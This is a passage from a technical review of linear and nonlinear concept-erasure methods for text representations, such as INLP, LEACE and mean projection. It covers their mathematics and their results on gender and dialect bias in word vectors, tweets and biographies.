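To see why it holds, let $S$ be the sum on the right. For any vector $h$, $h^{\top} S h = (w_1 \cdot h)^2 + \dots + (w_n \cdot h)^2$. A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so $S$ sends $h$ to zero exactly when every classifier does. In each round, the program adds the new term to $S$, recomputes the projection onto the nullspace of $S$, and applies it to the original vectors. This gives a valid projection onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces even if the classifiers are not orthogonal.

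For a binary attribute, each round of INLP lowers the rank of the vectors, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary, by at most one. If BERT's vectors vary in all 768 dimensions, 300 rounds leave at least 468. Each round removes more dimensions when the attribute has more values, because each classifier has several rows. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions.

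A last result limits how far a single round can change the distance between two texts. Let $d$ be the distance between the vectors $h$ and $h'$ before the projection and $d_P$ the distance after it. Then

$$(d - d_P)^2 \le (w \cdot h - w \cdot h')^2$$

By the Pythagorean theorem, $d_P^2 = d^2 - (w \cdot h - w \cdot h')^2$, where $d$ and $d_P$ are the distances between $h$ and $h'$ before and after projection. If two vectors are 5 apart and differ by 3 along $w$, projection reduces their distance to 4, a change of 1, which is within the limit of 3. Two texts with the same score on the attribute classifier stay exactly the same distance apart.

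This bound offers limited protection because it covers only one round. When the directions are orthogonal, the squared differences add up over the rounds, so the total change can be large. The bound also applies only to distances, not to how useful the representations remain. If $w$ carries information about the task as well as the attribute, the projection removes both.

### Learned and hand-picked directions

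Researchers already used projection for debiasing before INLP, but they chose the directions by hand. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Their vectors had 300 dimensions and came from Google News articles. The occupations closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

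Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other senses, as when a company "grandfathers" a regulation. The team therefore computed the principal components of the differences, which are the directions that account for most of their variation. One component accounted for most of the variation by itself, and they used it as the gender direction $g$.

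The first of their two corrections applies to words that should be neutral, such as "receptionist". It uses the same projection as INLP and then restores the vector's length to one:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{v - (g \cdot v)\,g}{\lVert v - (g \cdot v)\,g \rVert}$$

The second step applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It replaces the parts of the two vectors outside the gender direction with their average $\nu$ and places the words on either side of it, at $\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; g$. "Babysit" is then equally far from both words. The method removes gender only from words on the neutral list, so "queen" keeps its gender, whereas INLP projects every vector.

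Ravfogel and colleagues compared learned and hand-picked directions on GloVe, another set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 words at each extreme of the he–she direction and labelled them male- or female-biased. A linear SVM initially separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Linear classification accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7% after they removed ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between the vectors of a word pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

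The labels were defined using the he–she direction, which was among the ten removed by hand. A classifier can still predict them from other directions that correlate with it. Similarly, in the worked example, projecting out the best classifier's direction did not make the group means equal.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues later reported that removing between one and ten principal components of such differences did not significantly change the accuracy of predicting gender. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier drop to 80.7%, because ten principal components of ten differences should span the same space as the differences themselves. Both results still favour learned directions.

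Hand-picked directions need only a few word pairs, whereas INLP needs a label for every vector it trains on. But hand-picked directions are hard to apply to the classifiers considered here, because their vectors represent whole texts and an attribute such as dialect has no obvious counterpart to "he" and "she".

INLP's vectors are not free of gender information either. In the notes to their code, *nullspace projection* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues urge users not to treat the vectors as "gender-neutral embeddings", because they used one simple definition of gender association and tested it on only a few benchmarks.

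### Using the projection in a text classifier

To debias a text classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues insert the projection between the encoder and the last layer:

1. Train the encoder and head on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and compute $h = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ for every training text.
3. Run INLP on these vectors and their attribute labels to obtain $P$.
4. Train the last layer again, on $Ph$ instead of $h$.

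The final classifier is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{head}'\big(P\,\mathrm{enc}(x)\big)$$

The last step is necessary because the old head may have relied on directions that the projection removed. Since the head is linear, its weight matrix $W'$ and the projection $P$ can be multiplied in advance into a single matrix $W'P$, so the debiased classifier is no slower than the original. It also needs no attribute labels after training.

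For the tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues used DeepMoji followed by a network with one hidden layer, and applied INLP to that hidden layer. For the biographies, they used BERT without training it further on occupations, and applied INLP to its final vector for each text. Later comparisons follow the same procedure. Han and colleagues run INLP on the hidden layer of a trained model and put a linear classifier on top, and *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) also trains the model before projecting its representations.

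The encoder therefore never adapts to the loss of information. In adversarial debiasing, the encoder can learn other ways to represent the task while it hides the attribute, but in INLP the head can use only the information that remains after projection. However, INLP works on any trained encoder, including one that is too expensive to retrain.

The head has to be linear because guardedness covers only linear classifiers, and a deeper head could recover the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed in 2022 that even a linear head trained on guarded vectors can sometimes use the attribute if it has more than two classes. Such a head computes one linear score per class and picks the highest, which is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a linear last layer trained on guarded vectors could not take the attribute into account.

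For example, a head with four classes can give each of the four points from the beginning of this section its own label, which then reveals the group exactly. With two classes, the predictions provably reveal no more than the vectors do, provided that the classifiers output only two possible probability values.

They also tested this on the biographies, using another linear method to remove gender. Heads with four to eight outputs, trained specifically to expose gender, recovered it almost perfectly. An ordinary occupation classifier isn't trained to expose gender and may reveal much less, but with 28 classes there is no guarantee.

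### Training each classifier within one class

An attribute that is guarded across a whole dataset can still be linearly predictable within a class. In the four-point example, let the first coordinate stand for sentiment, with positive values for happy tweets. The two groups have the same mean over all tweets, but among happy tweets group A lies at $(1, 1)$ and group B at $(1, -1)$, so the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Equal opportunity compares people within a class, so group information that remains there can do harm.

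Ravfogel and colleagues therefore refine the algorithm. In each round, they choose a task class, such as nurses, at random and train the attribute classifier only on examples from that class. They then project the vectors from every class. Over many rounds, this should make the attribute linearly guarded within each class. They use this refinement in their experiments on tweets and biographies.

With 28 occupations and 300 rounds, each occupation gets about eleven rounds on average if all are equally likely. In small occupations, a linear classifier can separate men from women partly through chance patterns in the sample. For example, only about 900 training biographies describe rappers, while BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. Some of the directions INLP removes in rounds for small occupations may therefore have little to do with gender in general.

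The refinement also changes INLP's goal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a binary attribute and a binary task label are associated, a representation can guard the attribute both over the whole dataset and within each class only if it loses all linear information about the task.

Moji's training data illustrate the conflict. Suppose the refinement has worked perfectly, so that happy tweets have the same mean vector $\mu_H$ in both dialects and sad tweets the same mean $\mu_S$. Of the AAE tweets 80% are happy, and of the SAE tweets 20%. The difference between the overall means of the two groups is then

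$$(0.8\,\mu_H + 0.2\,\mu_S) - (0.2\,\mu_H + 0.8\,\mu_S) = 0.6\,(\mu_H - \mu_S)$$

This is zero only if happy and sad tweets have the same mean, and then no linear head could learn sentiment from them. If the plain algorithm makes the overall means equal but the happy and sad means still differ, dialect must remain linearly predictable within at least one sentiment class.

On such a dataset, the refined algorithm should therefore stop when accuracy falls to chance within each class, rather than over the whole dataset. The conflict disappears when the attribute and the label are unrelated, as in a version of Moji with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect.

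He and colleagues ran their experiments on images rather than text, and used the eraser of Belrose and colleagues rather than INLP. After they removed an attribute across a whole dataset of face photographs, it was still predictable within task classes for all four encoders they tried. Test results over the whole dataset differed more from those within classes when the attribute and task were more strongly associated. The proof does not depend on the kind of data or on how a method reaches guardedness, so it also applies to INLP.

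## What nullspace projection removed in experiments and what it left

In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, tweets and biographies. They measured how much gender information remained in the word vectors and whether the finished tweet and biography classifiers treated groups more equally.

### Word vectors

The first experiment used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral, then trained linear SVMs to tell the three groups apart. After 35 rounds of projection, a linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about chance level. Most of that drop came in the first ten rounds.

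A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but an SVM with an RBF kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. One nonlinear classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that the gender information is gone.

Ravfogel and colleagues then ran a set of tests from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, who had used them against earlier debiasing methods, including the hand-picked projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Gonen and Goldberg argued that removing a gender direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They looked for this remaining bias in four ways:

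- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorts the most biased words into two clusters without seeing their labels. If the clusters match the two genders, the vectors still encode gender.
- **Association.** A statistical test checks whether male and female first names differ in their closeness to career and family words, to mathematics and arts words, and to science and arts words. A small p-value indicates an association.
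- **Neighbours.** For each profession, the test counts how many of the nearest words were originally male- or female-biased, and correlates this with the profession's own original bias.
- **Classification.** A nonlinear classifier learns gender from some of the biased words and predicts it for the rest.

| Test | Hand-picked projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Match between clusters and gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 0.31% |
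| p-values of the three association tests, after debiasing | 0, 0.00016, 0.0467 | 0.855, 0.302, 0.761 |
| Correlation for neighbours of professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.852 → 0.734 |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 85.0% after INLP (network) |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the two teams used different word vectors and different measures of cluster overlap. INLP did far better on clustering and association, but its correlation on neighbours fell no further than the older method's. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male-biased in this test only because it is close to other scientific words that were originally male-biased. Any projection that preserves meaning will keep such words together. But Gonen and Goldberg's concern still applies, because a classifier that screens résumés could learn from stereotypical words to favour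 men without using an explicit gender direction.

The projection did little visible damage to meaning. On four tests that compare the similarity of word vectors with human judgements, the correlations rose by between 0.044 and 0.116. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since a projection can only lose information. They suggest that many words have a gender component that doesn't affect how people judge similarity.

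Even when INLP succeeds on new words, the labels of the words or texts used to fit the projection may still be recoverable. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, applied INLP to whole datasets of product reviews. When he trained classifiers on part of a projected dataset and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell far below chance, in some cases to zero.

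Johansson proves why this happens for a simpler method that makes the two groups' means equal. Suppose both means are at 0 and group A has ten members, one of them at 9. Without that member, the mean of the other nine is −1. The member at 9 is closer to group B's mean than to the mean of the other nine, so a classifier that picks the nearest mean assigns it to group B. The same holds for every other member that is not at the mean. INLP also left texts close to texts with the opposite label, and an algorithm that groups dissimilar texts together could often reconstruct the original labels perfectly. Johansson expects little harm if the vectors are used only to train a classifier, but he warns against publishing a projected dataset as if it were free of the attribute.

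### Tweets

In the second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the link between dialect and sentiment. At a ratio of 0.8, AAE tweets made up 80% of the happy class and 20% of the sad class, as in Moji's standard training data. At 0.5, dialect and sentiment were unrelated.

| Ratio | TPR gap in points, before → after | Accuracy in %, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 → 16 | 76 → 75 |
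| 0.6 | 29 → 22 | 78 → 74 |
| 0.7 | 38 → 24 | 81 → 66 |
| 0.8 | 45 → 15 | 84 → 67 |

INLP narrowed the gap most where it was widest, but accuracy also fell by 17 points there. Some of that lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a shortcut. If the gap is 45 points in both classes, a classifier can correctly label at most 100% of one group's tweets and 55% of the other's in each class. Its accuracy on balanced test data would then be at most 77.5%. The classifier scored 84% before INLP, so the test tweets were probably skewed as well.

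On that assumption, we can estimate the rates behind the last row. Before INLP, the classifier recognised about 93% of tweets from the larger group in each class and 48% from the smaller, since $0.8 \times 93 + 0.2 \times 48 = 84$. Afterwards, if the same group was still ahead, the rates were about 70% and 55%. The rate rose 7 points for the smaller group and fell 23 for the larger, so the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for the larger group. On balanced test data, accuracy would have fallen 8 points, from 70.5% to 62.5%, rather than 17.

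### Biographies

The third experiment used the 28 occupations in Bios and three ways of representing a biography: word counts, a sum of FastText word vectors, and BERT's vector for the whole text.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
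| BERT | 300 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, the fairness score rose from 81.6 to 90.5, while accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The last column gives the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and how much better the classifier recognises women than men. INLP weakened this correlation with every representation. With FastText, the remaining correlation of 0.425 is well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues reported for summed word vectors after deleting names and pronouns from the text.

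INLP raised accuracy on word-count vectors. These vectors have one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, so 100 rounds remove only a small part of them. That may explain why accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose.

### The number of rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary. On the tweets with a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds narrowed the gap considerably and barely affected accuracy. After that, the gap and accuracy both fell more steeply. The large loss of accuracy in the table therefore suggests that the run went well beyond 180 rounds. A developer needs validation data with attribute labels to choose a stopping point.

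Long runs also remove information that has little to do with the attribute. In the word-count classifier for biographies, the words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also "specializes", "english", "practices" and the comma. The weights of words considered gender-biased changed only 1.23 times as much as the average word's. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that some of the unrelated words correlate with gender by chance in this dataset.

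The number of rounds needed depends on the attribute. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies INLP to reward models, which score language models' answers and can favour long ones regardless of quality. In one model, a single round lowered the AUC for answer length from 0.996 to 0.509. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Gender seems to be more spread out. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) found it distributed across several dimensions in a Dutch version of BERT.

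Later rounds may also remove a different kind of direction than the first round does. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses INLP to find the directions that encode an assigned persona in the language model Llama 3. For a persona that writes in emojis, the first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.763 with the difference between the group means (1 would mean the same direction). Later directions were almost orthogonal to that difference.

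### Whether the attribute classifier relies on task features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma dispute INLP's assumption that an attribute classifier uses only directions that belong to the attribute. They consider a case that should be easy for INLP, in which some coordinates of the vector hold only task information, others hold only attribute information, and the attribute coordinates alone separate the groups perfectly. They prove that a classifier trained for the widest margin will still use the task coordinates if these also separate the groups correctly among the points closest to the boundary.

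In a small example of how this happens, the first coordinate encodes the task and the second encodes the attribute. Group A has texts at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and group B has texts at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly, and the closest points are 1 from its boundary. A classifier that uses the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ also separates them perfectly, but every point is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary. An SVM therefore learns the second classifier, which gives the task and the attribute equal weight.

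Projecting out this direction does two kinds of damage:

- **Mixing.** The texts at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ had the same task value, but after the projection their first coordinates are 0 and 2. A task classifier that had ignored the attribute would now treat them differently.
- **Loss.** The texts at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have opposite task values, but both end up at $(0, 0)$, where no classifier can tell them apart. A second round would delete the only remaining dimension.

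To test the argument on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained a "clean" RoBERTa classifier, one that did not use the attribute. They trained it only on examples with a single attribute value, so the attribute could not help with the task. INLP should not change such a classifier. They ran INLP on datasets with different degrees of correlation between task and attribute, and kept the task head frozen.

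In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to be removed was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two tweet tasks, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not reliably help. In a task on artificial texts, the classifier detected number words and the attribute was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

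The frozen head makes these results look worse than they would under the procedure of Ravfogel and colleagues, who retrain the last layer. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if developers retrain a linear head without regularisation, its predictions depend only on which directions the projection deletes, not on how it mixes the rest. Retraining can therefore compensate for mixing, but it cannot restore a deleted task direction. The paper, co-written by INLP's first author, acknowledges that erasure methods tend to remove task information and proposes a projection that preserves more of it.

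*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) repeated the clean-classifier test with BERT. INLP again damaged task performance more as the correlation grew. On artificial data with known task and attribute directions, INLP removed mixtures of the two, including a direction that predicted the task better than it predicted the attribute.

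Training each attribute classifier within one task class, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for tweets and biographies, should reduce the amount of task information that projection removes. Among happy tweets alone, the sentiment label is constant, so it can't help predict dialect. But their sentiment classifier still lost 17 points of accuracy on the most skewed tweets. Part of the loss came from no longer being able to use dialect to predict sentiment, and the many rounds of projection may account for much of the rest.

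### Inside language models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied INLP to general language models instead of classifiers. For gender, they trained the attribute classifiers to tell whether a Wikipedia sentence contained a male word, a female word or neither. One of their benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a less stereotypical version. The ideal score is 50%. INLP lowered BERT's score for gender from 57.3% to 51.2%, but raised its score for race from 62.3% to 68.0%. The results for religion were mixed, and the changes were small.

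The models also became worse at predicting text. GPT-2's perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 30.2 to 42.5 after gender debiasing. Meade and colleagues note that a model choosing at random would get a perfect score of 50% on the stereotype tests, so a better score may partly reflect a worse model. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT's average score was only a point lower with INLP than without it, and GPT-2's was unchanged. Meade and colleagues think fine-tuning restores the information a task needs. It could also restore gender information, which these task scores would not measure.

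In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) still use INLP as a baseline, applying it to BERT vectors of biographies and tweets. On the biographies, they report that INLP and most of the other older methods either lose much more occupation accuracy than their nonlinear method or leave considerably more gender information that a newly trained classifier can detect.

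## Whether one projection is enough, and removing nonlinear information

INLP often deletes dozens or hundreds of directions, but linear guardedness requires deleting only one for an attribute with two values. Several later methods find that direction without repeated rounds, and others try to hide the attribute from nonlinear classifiers as well.

### Why one direction is enough

By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, vectors are linearly guarded, in the sense of loss, exactly when all groups have the same mean. The earlier proof covered one half of this, that equal means are sufficient. They are also necessary. Let $z$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let $p$ be group A's share of the texts, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\delta$ the difference between the two groups' means. Under squared loss, the best constant guess is $p$. Now add a small multiple $a$ of the text's score along $\delta$:

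$$\hat{z} = p + a\,\delta\cdot(h-\mu)$$

The expected squared error changes by

$$a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta\cdot h) - 2a\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

For a small positive $a$, the second term outweighs the first and the error falls. So whenever $\delta$ is not zero, some linear predictor has lower error than the constant predictor.

Removing $\delta$ is therefore enough to guard a binary attribute. With $k$ groups, the differences between means span at most $k-1$ dimensions. INLP needed two rounds in the earlier example, where $\delta = (2, 2, 0)$, only because it removed its classifiers' directions instead of $\delta$. So the fact that INLP ran for many rounds is not evidence that the linear information was spread over many dimensions.

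### Mean projection against 35 rounds of INLP

Haghighatkhah and colleagues turned this into a method called mean projection, which projects out the difference between the two group means. They used it to repeat the GloVe experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues. One projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-biased from female-biased words to 50.6%, a level that INLP reached after 14 rounds.

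| Test on GloVe vectors | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a nonlinear network | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Changed neighbours of random words, out of 120 | 8 | 43 |
| Correlation with human similarity judgements | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| Association of gender with career and family | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Association of gender with mathematics and arts | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Association of gender with science and arts | 0.110 | −0.310 |

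Mean projection changed the vectors much less than INLP did. INLP brought the association score closer to the ideal of zero on the first two tests, but on the third it overshot and produced a bias in the opposite direction. INLP also raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.373, whereas mean projection barely changed it.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether these results came from later rounds removing subtler gender information. They followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions and repeated this 500 times. The correlation with human judgements rose to 0.478 on average, close to INLP's figure. Random projections alone raised it to 0.447. The association scores also came close to INLP's on the first test and were nearer to zero on the third, but only when a gender projection came first. Most of INLP's apparent gains therefore come from having fewer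 dimensions. This casts doubt on Ravfogel and colleagues' suggestion that similarity scores improved because the vectors had lost an irrelevant gender component.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied 28 mean projections to the biographies, one per occupation. With BERT's vectors, this was more accurate than 300 rounds of INLP (75.2% against 74.7%) but left a larger TPR gap (0.083 against 0.065). With FastText, mean projection was slightly better on both measures. With word counts, they report a gap of only 0.001. This is hard to believe because the test data contain roughly 35 female rappers, so one more correct answer among them would shift that group's rate by almost three points and the combined gap by up to 0.005.

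Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose that after the projection 99 members of group A lie at 0 and one lies at 100, while all 100 members of group B lie at 1. Both means are 1, so the groups are guarded under the loss definition, but the rule "A if below 0.5" is right for 199 of the 200. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose using the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that every plane through it has many of the group's points on both sides. For two groups of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, this guarantees only that the best linear classifier makes at least 25 mistakes. The median also takes a lot of computation in so many dimensions, and they did not test it.

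### R-LACE, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE

Other researchers reached nearly the same projection by different routes. R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, is a game between a projection $P$ that deletes a fixed number of directions and a linear classifier:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_i L\big(w\cdot P h_i + b,\; z_i\big)$$

The classifier learns to predict the attribute from the projected vectors, and the projection is chosen to maximize the lowest loss the classifier can reach. The encoder stays fixed, unlike in adversarial debiasing. For linear regression, this minimax problem has an exact solution, which removes the direction $X^{\top}y$. If the vectors have a mean of zero, this direction is parallel to $\delta$. For other losses, the classifier and projection usually have to be trained against each other.

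Spectral attribute removal (SAL) starts from the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. With the attribute written as a vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ that has a 1 in the position of the text's group and 0 elsewhere, SAL computes

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{z}_i^{\top}$$

A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the text vectors covary most with the attribute, and SAL projects out the top $k$. With two groups and centred vectors, both columns of $\Omega$ are parallel to $\delta$, so SAL removes the same direction as mean projection.

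LEACE asks which linear change, with a constant shift allowed, guards the attribute while moving the vectors as little as possible on average. Its formula, as He and colleagues state it, is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" them, so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the part along the whitened mean difference, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

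For two groups, LEACE and mean projection are both special cases of one formula, apart from a constant shift:

$$r(h) = h - \frac{v\cdot(h-\mu)}{v\cdot\delta}\;\delta$$

Each text moves along $\delta$, and the vector $v$ determines how far. Any $v$ that is not orthogonal to $\delta$ makes the group means equal. Mean projection uses $v = \delta$, and LEACE uses $v = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which in the three-coordinate example points along $(2, 0.5, 0)$, the direction of INLP's first classifier. LEACE therefore uses the best classifier's direction to determine how far each text moves but moves it along the mean difference, whereas INLP uses the classifier's direction for both. If the overall mean is zero, the average squared change to a vector is 7 for INLP's two rounds, 4.5 for mean projection and 3.6 for LEACE.

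SPLINCE, the projection that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proposed in 2025, also protects the task by keeping the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. If the task label is binary and $c$ is this covariance, choosing a $v$ orthogonal to $c$ preserves it. This is possible unless $c$ is parallel to $\delta$. But the conflict that He and colleagues proved remains. If the attribute and label are associated, keeping the task signal leaves the attribute linearly predictable within classes.

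Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete exactly one direction, $\delta$, so given the earlier result of Holstege and colleagues, a linear head retrained without regularisation would make the same predictions after any of them. The choice between them matters when developers keep the old head, regularise the new one or use a nonlinear head.

### INLP and LEACE on selected predictions

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared INLP and LEACE in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*. Their method is for developers who cannot retrain a model and may not want to change all its predictions. It computes each prediction with and without erasure, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ (by Kullback–Leibler divergence), and uses the debiased version only where the difference is largest. They use validation data to choose the share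 of predictions to replace, up to 15%.

They tested this on Moji and on Bios-2, a subset of the biographies with only nurses and surgeons. The table gives the DTO, for which lower is better, with LEACE applied to every linear layer of the head:

| Test set | Untreated | INLP, all | LEACE, all | INLP, selected | LEACE, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji, skewed | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 39.7 | 36.2 |
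| Moji, balanced | 41.5 | 40.9 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 29.1 |
| Bios-2, skewed | 10.1 | 9.1 | 43.4 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Bios-2, balanced | 12.8 | 11.7 | 46.0 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

With selection, LEACE won on all four test sets. Part of this advantage comes from applying it to several layers. When Kuzmin and colleagues applied it only to the last hidden layer, it still won clearly on Moji but did slightly worse than INLP on Bios-2.

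When applied to every prediction, LEACE reduced accuracy on the skewed Bios-2 test set from 96.7% to 64.0%, while INLP kept it at 95.8%. The likely reason is that gender and occupation are closely linked in the training data. Female nurses and male surgeons make up 89% of the biographies, and about 90% of the women are nurses, compared with only 13% of the men. As on Moji's skewed data, making the gender means equal can therefore also remove the difference between the occupation means. INLP, however, raised the fairness score only from 90.4 to 92.0.

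### Hiding the attribute from nonlinear classifiers

After any of these linear methods, a neural network can still recover most of the information the method was meant to remove. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) report in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that a network predicted gender from BERT's vectors of biographies with 99.4% accuracy before LEACE and 98.6% after.

**Gradient-based projection.** Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, kept INLP's loop but replaced its linear classifier with a network that has one hidden layer. Let $f(h)$ be the network's score, which is positive for one group and negative for the other. Their method, IGBP, moves each vector towards the boundary where the score is zero:

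$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{f(h)}{\lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(h)$$

If $f$ is linear without a constant term, this is INLP's projection. A network with ReLU units is linear within each small region of the space, so IGBP applies a different projection in each region. It then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats the step.

| Data and method | Task accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) | Leakage to a network (%) |
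|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BERT), untreated | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 |
| R-LACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 |
| IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| Tweets (DeepMoji), untreated | 73.9 | 30.2 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 69.6 | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| R-LACE | 73.0 | 13.5 | 61.9 |
| IGBP | 72.9 | 9.2 | 56.5 |

IGBP did better than INLP on every measure here. R-LACE left a gap no larger than INLP's and lost far less accuracy, which supports the case against using many rounds of linear projection. When Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on occupations before debiasing, IGBP had lower accuracy than INLP (83.7% against 85.1%) but left a smaller gap (9.6 against 12.7 points).

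An SVM with an RBF kernel recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 94.4% accuracy after INLP and 69.9% after IGBP. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported only chance-level accuracy after INLP for this type of classifier, so the outcome must depend on details of the set-up.

IGBP's main drawback is the computation it requires after training. Developers can merge all of INLP's rounds into one matrix, but with IGBP each new text has to pass through every trained network in turn.

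**Density matching.** LEOPARD, the method of Saillenfest and Lemberger, returns to a single orthogonal projection but asks more of it than equal means. It looks for a projection after which the two groups have the same distribution. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are projected vectors from group A, $b$ and $b'$ are from group B, and $k$ is a similarity that shrinks with distance. With the Gaussian similarity they use, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. A version that removes the linear information with LEACE first works better, and gave these results on the biographies:

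| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy of a network (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (untreated) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| 450 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Always guessing the larger gender would score 53.5%. Removing one direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, but a linear projection has to remove hundreds to stop a neural network, and occupation accuracy falls as it removes more. Saillenfest and Lemberger give no figures for INLP. In the experiments of Iskander and colleagues, INLP left gender accuracy at 95.8% with a similar occupation accuracy of 75.7%, so LEOPARD seems to choose its directions much better. But Iskander and colleagues used a larger network to predict gender, which may account for part of the difference.

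Training LEOPARD requires comparing all pairs of texts in a batch, and the batches for biographies held 8,192 texts. The finished projection is a single matrix, and applying it takes as little computation as applying INLP's.

**An autoencoder.** In October 2026 Simai and colleagues dropped the restriction to linear projections. Their encoder $e$ compresses the text's vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs the vector from the code and the attribute label. Training minimises

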